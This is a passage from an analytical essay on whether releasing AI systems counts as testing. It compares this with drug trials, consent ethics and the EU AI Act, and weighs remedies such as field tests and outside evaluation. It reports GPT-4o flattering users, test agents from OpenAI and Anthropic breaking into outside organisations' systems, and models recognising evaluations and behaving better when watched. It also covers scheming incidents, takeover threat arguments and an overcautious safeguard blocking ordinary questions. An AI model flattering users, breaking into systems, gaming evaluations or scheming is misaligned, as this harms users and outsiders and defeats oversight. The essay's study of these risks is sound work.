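Outsiders need to see the results as well, because a company has reasons to present its product favourably. Waymo must report its crashes to American regulators, and it publishes enough data for other researchers to repeat its calculations. OpenAI's two accounts of the GPT-4o update are unusually frank, but the company chose what to include, and neither includes an estimate of how many people acted on the model's bad advice.

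Finally, the company must be able and willing to withdraw the system. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o within a day because the model ran on its own computers. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. Even a quick withdrawal only prevents further harm, and some failures cannot be undone.

Waymo comes closest to meeting all these conditions. The GPT-4o update had a comparison group, and OpenAI withdrew it quickly, but the company was not measuring flattery. It is hard to see what a release tests if it meets none of these conditions.

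### Field testing

Companies can study real use without releasing a system to everyone. In a field test, researchers watch ordinary people use an AI system over several days or weeks in a protected setting. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues propose this in *Reality Check* (2025) as a complement to benchmarks, which mostly score single answers to fixed questions, and to red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Field testing is meant to show what happens in normal use, including how people change their behaviour as they get used to the system.

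Schwartz and colleagues recommend assigning people to versions at random and not telling them which one. They also want researchers to follow the rules that protect human subjects, record what people do after a conversation, and have others label what happened in it. This could involve hundreds or thousands of volunteers.

A field test would probably have caught GPT-4o's flattery. Suppose OpenAI had given 2,000 volunteers the new version and 2,000 the old one for two weeks. Reviewers who didn't know which version they were reading could have marked every answer that praised a bad plan. Because the flattery was common, a difference between the groups should have appeared quickly. The volunteers could also have reported decisions they made on the chatbot's advice, which a thumbs-up does not record.

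Rare harms would be much harder to find. If none of the 2,000 people with the new version came to serious harm, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 2,000, by the rule of three. Among 500 million weekly users, that would be 750,000 people. The rate among the public could be higher still if the volunteers were healthier or more careful than most users.

*Reality Check* argues for field testing but doesn't report a trial of it, and Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that such work is slower and more expensive than running a benchmark. A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks might not wait for the results. It could still run field tests for the largest changes, then release the system to 1% of users before everyone else. At 100 million conversations a day, that 1% would have a million conversations on the first day. If monitoring would catch every serious failure and found none,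 and those users were typical, the company could rule out more than about 300 serious failures a day at full scale. Volunteers in the field test would at least have agreed to take part, unlike most people who used the flattering version of ChatGPT.

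## The case against counting release as testing

Critics deny that the GPT-4o update counts as a test just because OpenAI learned something from it. They object that the people affected never agreed to take part, that companies usually collect evidence too loosely to learn much, and that some failures would be so catastrophic that nobody could try again. Better statistics would address only the second objection.

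### How drug companies test

In 2023 a Microsoft vice president, Yusuf Mehdi, defended early release by saying "you can't build the perfect product in a lab". *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024) criticizes this attitude and recommends that companies keep new products in the lab until they have fully tested them and made them safe. No company could meet that standard for rare failures, because lab testing involves too few conversations to reveal them.

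Medicine offers a more useful standard. In *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, published in The Hill, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi imagines a drug company that promises to deal with a drug's known safety problems through "gradual iterative deployment", a phrase Sam Altman had used about OpenAI's products. He argues that nobody would take the company seriously, because drug companies have to make a case for safety before they can sell a drug.

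The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides trials on people into four phases. The last column below gives the nearest equivalent for a chatbot.

| Stage | Who takes the drug | Main question | For a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | Animals | Is it safe enough to try on people? | Benchmarks and red teaming |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 volunteers | What dose is safe? | Use by the company's staff |
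| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work, and what are the side effects? | Early access for selected outsiders |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it work better than a placebo or an existing treatment? | An A/B test on a small share of users |
| Approval | – | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | The company's own decision |
| Phase 4 | Patients in ordinary care | Are there rare or long-term harms? | General release |

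People in a drug trial know they are in one, have consented to it, and can leave whenever they like. An independent committee has also reviewed the study. People in a chatbot company's A/B test often don't know there are two versions. A drug company also can't approve its own drug. By the FDA's rough figures, about 6 in 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3, so the trials keep most failed drugs from reaching the public.

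Regulators still learn from the use of drugs after approval. A side effect that appears in none of 3,000 patients might still affect as many as 1 in 1,000 people, by the rule of three. Phase 4 exists partly for this reason. The comparison therefore supports watching a product closely after release, but not skipping the earlier phases. Mizrahi goes too far when he calls iterative deployment "utterly empty as a safety measure", since OpenAI has found and fixed faults that way.

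In other respects AI is unlike a drug. A pill contains the same molecule throughout its trials, while a company might update a chatbot several times during a one-year study. Delay also has drawbacks. Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, written by an anonymous biologist, calls the comparison with drugs superficial and raises the concern that strict rules would hold back AI that could help discover treatments. It also criticizes Claude Fable 5's safeguards at release for blocking questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework.

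Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) asks why people would insist on a decade of trials for a new cancer drug when nobody asked for any before the iPhone went on sale. One likely reason is that a drug's harms appear in the patient who took it, so doctors can often trace them. A phone's effects on sleep, friendship or politics are spread across millions of people, including some who don't own one, which makes the harms harder to trace but not necessarily smaller.

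### Consent and its substitutes

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that a new technology is an experiment on society whether or not anyone plans it as one. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described. People can still change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do, and by the time they know, it is often too entrenched to change.

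Van de Poel thinks even better prediction will always miss some of a technology's effects, and prefers to introduce the technology gradually, monitor what happens and adjust. This is close to OpenAI's position, but van de Poel thinks such an experiment is acceptable only under conditions like those that protect people in medical research.

Van de Poel wants a democratically legitimate body to approve the experiment, rather than requiring consent from every affected person. A company could not identify all those people, and if it could, any one of them would have a veto, however much everyone else stood to gain. Nobody can give fully informed consent to unknown risks either. He adds further conditions to stop a majority from sacrificing a few people for its own benefit. He lists 16 conditions in all, based on four principles of medical ethics. The table groups them and applies them to the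 GPT-4o update.

| Principle | Van de Poel's conditions | The GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Try other reasonable ways of learning first; monitor risks and protect privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks; scale up deliberately; avoid lock-in; don't undermine resilience | OpenAI monitored the update and reversed it within days, but it had taken only about a day to reach everyone |
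| Do good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what | A better assistant was a reasonable hope, and OpenAI was plainly responsible |
| Respect autonomy | Inform the people involved; get approval from a democratically legitimate body; let people influence the experiment and withdraw from it | No public body approved it, and users could rate answers or stop using ChatGPT |
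| Be just | Protect vulnerable people; share risks and benefits fairly; reverse harm or compensate for it | OpenAI restored the old model but could not undo decisions people had made on its advice |

The update does fairly well on van de Poel's condition about being able to stop an experiment and badly on his condition about approval. He calls his list a first attempt, and some of the conditions are vague. It is hard to say how much a company must do to contain a chatbot's risks "as far as reasonably possible", or which democratic body could approve a product with users in most countries.

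Complaints about consent became more common in 2026. On 6 November the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told an audience in Berlin that everyone is a guinea pig in "an enormous experiment being run by a dozen people", according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*. Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work on the methods behind modern AI, said aircraft makers, builders and drug companies have to satisfy independent evaluators, while AI companies largely evaluate themselves. The New Republic made a similar charge in the title of an article, *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

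The ethical objection is strongest for people who never use the product. Customers have at least accepted the company's terms of service, and they can stop using the product. Their consent is weak, since few people read the terms and a general warning about errors does not describe what a particular update might do. Bystanders have agreed to nothing and often cannot withdraw. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's tests until the agents being tested attacked it, and a pedestrian cannot choose which self-driving cars are tested on her street.

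### What an uncontrolled release can miss

Most product releases have no plan as definite as a clinical trial's protocol, in which researchers state in advance what they want to find out, whom they will compare and when they will stop.

A company that doesn't state a hypothesis in advance can choose its evidence afterwards. Suppose an update makes no real difference, and the company checks 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of seeming to improve by luck. The chance that at least one seems to improve is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An honest company could easily fool itself this way. A company that did state its hypothesis could also fool itself if it never thought to measure the harm that occurred.

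In many large drug trials, an independent committee reviews the results at planned points and can recommend ending the trial if patients on the new drug are doing badly. Researchers agree on these stopping rules beforehand because they know that they will find reasons to continue once they have spent years on a drug. An AI company that monitors its own release without a threshold for withdrawal has to decide whether to stop while under pressure from customers, investors and rivals.

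The painkiller Vioxx shows why a comparison group matters for detecting slow harms. It went on sale in 1999, and tens of millions of people took it. Heart attacks are common among older people, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to blame the drug. There had been a warning in an early trial, but Merck, the manufacturer, attributed the result to a protective effect of the comparison drug. Five years of ordinary use had not settled the question when, in 2004, a trial with about 2,600 people found that those taking Vioxx had roughly twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as those taking a placebo. Merck then withdrew the drug.

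AI could cause harms that are even harder to see. Suppose a chatbot raised the share of its users who become depressed each year from 8% to 8.4%. Among 100 million users, that would be an extra 400,000 people a year, but no single case would look unusual. A randomised study would need about 74,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only a company with a very popular product could easily run such a study, which is a reason to design some releases as experiments. The study would have to start before everyone had the chatbot, because it needs a comparison group without it.

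Users' reactions may not reveal the problem. The Indian Express' *Users increasingly likely to follow AI chatbot's advice without question* describes a study in which researchers from Anthropic and the University of Toronto used software to examine about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. About 1 in 1,300 showed signs that Claude was distorting the user's view of reality, for example by supporting a conspiracy theory. In about 1 in 6,000, Claude seemed to be leading the user to act against their own values. At 100 million conversations a day, the lower rate would mean more than 16,000 such conversations daily. Users tended to like these exchanges at the time, but those who seemed to have acted on them tended to rate them poorly.

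This study is a good example of what a company can learn from real use when it looks for a specific harm. The researchers found that potentially harmful conversations were becoming more common, but without a control group they couldn't tell why. The cause might have been new models, new users or people trusting Claude with more personal problems.

Outsiders usually have much less information. Common Dreams' *‘Caught Red-Handed’* (2026) reported that a British research group had found nearly 700 incidents in which AI systems seemed to scheme against their users, and that the monthly number rose almost fivefold in about six months. The group collected the cases from posts on X. The cases show that such behaviour happens outside laboratories, but the number of posts could also have risen because more people were using AI or were interested in complaining about it.

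Anthropic has tried a better arrangement. It says it let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR each study about 250,000 conversations from before and after a model release. The researchers saw only summaries, to protect users' privacy. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* calls such sharing "largely unprecedented in AI". A before-and-after comparison is weaker than a randomised one because other things change in the same weeks, but the arrangement lets people outside the company choose the question.

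### Failures that allow no second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object that no amount of testing, in a lab or in public, can show that a system able to take over is safe. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that all the testing happens before an AI system could take over, while researchers can still make mistakes and correct the system. But the methods for giving it the right goals have to work once it could take over, because a system with the wrong goals could then prevent anyone from changing them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but may be unable to repair in flight.

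The argument is that a system too weak to take over has no real opportunity to show whether it would. It might behave well because it has good goals, or because behaving badly would gain it nothing. A shopkeeper who has only left a new assistant alone with £20 has learned little about what the assistant would do with £1 million. Training a more capable system could also produce different goals, or give it options that nobody thought to test.

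Paul Christiano replied to an earlier version of this argument in 2022. He pointed out that researchers can still learn beforehand even if they have only one chance at the critical moment. They can study smaller failures of the same kind, such as a model that deceives its supervisors to get a better score, and check whether a remedy that works on one model still works on the next. Similarly, engineers have landed probes on Mars even though they could not rehearse the whole landing there.

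This reply is more persuasive if progress is as gradual as OpenAI expects. But smaller steps also mean more steps. Suppose developers take 20 steps from today's systems to ones that could take over, and each step has a 1% chance of a change that makes earlier lessons fail. The chance of at least one such change is about 18%, and it is still about 18% if they take 40 steps with a 0.5% chance each. Gradual progress reduces the risk only if halving the size of a step more than halves its risk. If each of the 40 steps has a 0.25% chance, for example, the total falls to just under 10%. Developers could probably recover from most such changes, but nobody knows how to identify the exceptions.

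OpenAI's long-running model is evidence for both sides. Its persistence surprised the company, so the earlier lessons had not fully carried over, but staff noticed and corrected the behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares could argue that the correction worked only because the model was too weak to resist it.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument applies to laboratory testing as well as early release. If tests on weak systems cannot show how strong ones will behave, years of careful laboratory testing would not be enough either. They accept this, and want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. A person who finds their argument only partly convincing still has a more modest reason for caution, which is that a company should not use a release to find out about a failure it could not reverse.

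### Models that recognise tests

Researchers could address part of the shopkeeper's problem by giving a model a fake opportunity to seize power and watching what it does. This works only if the model mistakes the opportunity for a real one. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio compares AI systems to drivers who learn where the speed detectors are and slow down only there.

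Models are often good at noticing when they are being tested, as GPT-5.2 was with OpenAI's traditional tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues had models judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The best model scored 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for a group of people. The same year, Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence that recognising a test made models less likely to deceive. Good test results may therefore exaggerate how well models behave outside tests.

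Artificial scenarios can mislead in the other direction too. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described an Anthropic test in which Claude kept warning about a safety problem after a simulated Dario Amodei told it to stop. Because the researchers constructed the situation, it is hard to know how often a deployed model would face a similar one or respond the same way.

Release is a good way to find everyday faults such as flattery, because people's real conversations are the most realistic test there is. But a model that behaved well only until it had a chance to gain power would also behave well in ordinary use, where a request for a recipe or a spreadsheet gives it no such chance. The company would then learn little more from a release without problems than from a test without problems.

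Researchers may be able to see some of what a model doesn't write down. Popular Rationalism's *The Test That Knows It Is a Test* discusses a technique from Anthropic that lists concepts a model is holding internally and might soon express. Testers could use it to check whether a model has recognised a test without saying so, and discount the result if it has. The article rightly adds that such recognition doesn't show that the model is conscious, since the model only has to connect certain features of a task with testing.

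### Testing and release in EU law

The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, clearly distinguishes testing a system from releasing it. A company places an AI system or model on the market when it first supplies it for use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing. Iterative deployment therefore counts as release under the Act, however much the company learns from it, and calling a free chatbot a "preview" or an "experiment" would not change this.

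The Act has a separate category for testing in real-world conditions, which it defines as the temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Before release, a company can test certain high-risk systems this way, such as software that helps choose job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. A national authority has to approve the company's plan, although in many cases no reply within 30 days counts as approval. The test can last up to six months, or a year with an extension. Qualified people have to oversee it, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

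Participants must give informed consent. The company must tell them what the test is for, how long it will last and how to ask for a decision to be reversed, and it must keep a record of their agreement. They can leave at any time without giving a reason. Consent is not required for law enforcement tests, where asking for it might defeat the purpose, but these tests must not harm the people involved.

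These rules meet many of van de Poel's conditions, including approval by a public body. They would have required Robodebt's designers to try the scheme on people who had agreed to take part, and to cancel any false debts. But the rules protect the subjects of a planned test, and do not require consent from everyone the test might accidentally affect.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for real-world testing. The reason for the exemption is sensible, since a university should not need permission to run an experiment on its own computers. But the exemption depends on the assumption that an experiment on a company's own computers will stay there.

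### Tests that reached outsiders

In 2026, OpenAI's agents and Claude both broke into other organisations' systems during tests, which undermined that assumption. The victims had fewer protections than volunteers in an approved trial, because nobody had meant to involve them.

A lawyer for the companies could argue that these were tests of unreleased models and so fall under the exemption. A regulator could answer that a test stops being laboratory research once it reaches another company's computers. But the Act's category of real-world testing also fits poorly, because breaking into Hugging Face was not the agents' intended purpose, and the detailed rules cover high-risk systems such as recruitment software. The analysis would also differ if a model was already on the market when the company tested it.

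The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the research exemption excluded such tests from the Act. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. If the exemption applies, a company could have fewer duties under the Act when agents it is testing attack outsiders than when it sells a chatbot.

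California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Such a claim depends more on whether OpenAI should have expected the harm than on whether its models were in testing or on sale. OpenAI's own records may matter, since a team there noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet. The court has not yet decided whether that made the attack foreseeable.

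Anthropic wrote to Congress that its incidents were best understood as the result of "misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later retreated from this, according to a list of criticisms in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The distinction matters to researchers who want to prevent another incident, but much less to the organisations that Claude broke into, which had not consented to a break-in from either cause.

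### Comparing the remedies

Most of the proposed remedies would move some testing out of the companies' sole control. None of them answers every objection.

| Remedy | Main benefit | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with informed volunteers | The first people to face the risks have agreed to them | Rare failures and harm to bystanders |
| Release to selected users only | Fewer people can misuse the system | Selected users may behave unlike the public |
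| Outside testing before release | The company no longer judges itself | Harm during development |
| Evaluators inside companies | They can watch tests and internal use | They depend on the company for access |
| Waiting periods | People have time to understand warnings | Harms that take years to appear |
| Public reports of breaches | Other companies can look for the same fault | Reports come after the harm |

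Anthropic tried a restricted release in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos only to organisations that could use it to find and repair weaknesses in important software. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #163* that an open release would probably have "broken the internet". Restricted release is a sensible compromise for a model that is dangerous mainly because people could misuse it. It protects less against a model that might misbehave by itself, because a few dozen organisations could still give the model plenty of access.

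Outside testing would come closer to drug approval. In June, Dario Amodei compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposed a regulator like the one for American aviation. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment shows unacceptable risks. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a bill Anthropic later drafted would have the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, using an independent evaluator's assessment to support the request.

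A drug company has to show that its product is safe enough to sell, but under this bill the government would have to show in court that a model was too dangerous. That protects companies from arbitrary bans, but it works poorly for risks that nobody understands yet, because a lack of evidence would count in favour of release. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would revise that part to leave the states a larger role.

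Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) goes further. It calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the leading companies and government power to block risky training. The plan would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei does not support a general pause.

The waiting period is the most original part, because it applies before any public release. Bengio and the AI policy researcher Charlotte Stix had warned in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (2025) that companies' private development of AI was a danger to society. Two or three months would be long enough to find many faults like those OpenAI's staff found in their long-running model. The waiting period might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since those agents were taking a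 test, not building a successor. Evaluators inside OpenAI would have had a better chance of preventing it if they had seen the warning in May and understood it.

The plan's effect would depend largely on who decides that a model is "much stronger" and whether every leading company has to wait. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's prospectus suggests it will accept evaluators on its own but take the other steps only if its rivals do too. This is understandable for a company that fears losing its lead, but it means that most of the plan will have no effect until a government adopts it. Bengio wants more than a delay, and told CBS News that the urgent task was to stop the advance towards systems that people aren't sure how to control.

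A badly designed rule could increase the risk from a model before its release, even if it protects the public from the release itself. The White House has an unpublished framework for pre-release testing that reportedly encourages companies to wait until a model is nearly ready for the public before submitting it. Employees then have to stop using that model, according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed out that companies might respond by using earlier, less safe versions internally.

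Public reporting requires much less agreement about how dangerous AI is. In October 2026 Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and about 400 other scientists called for an international regulator and for companies to make AI breaches public, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. An international regulator could take years to set up, but a reporting rule could start with one country. Anthropic found its own incidents only when it searched its test records after OpenAI's disclosure.
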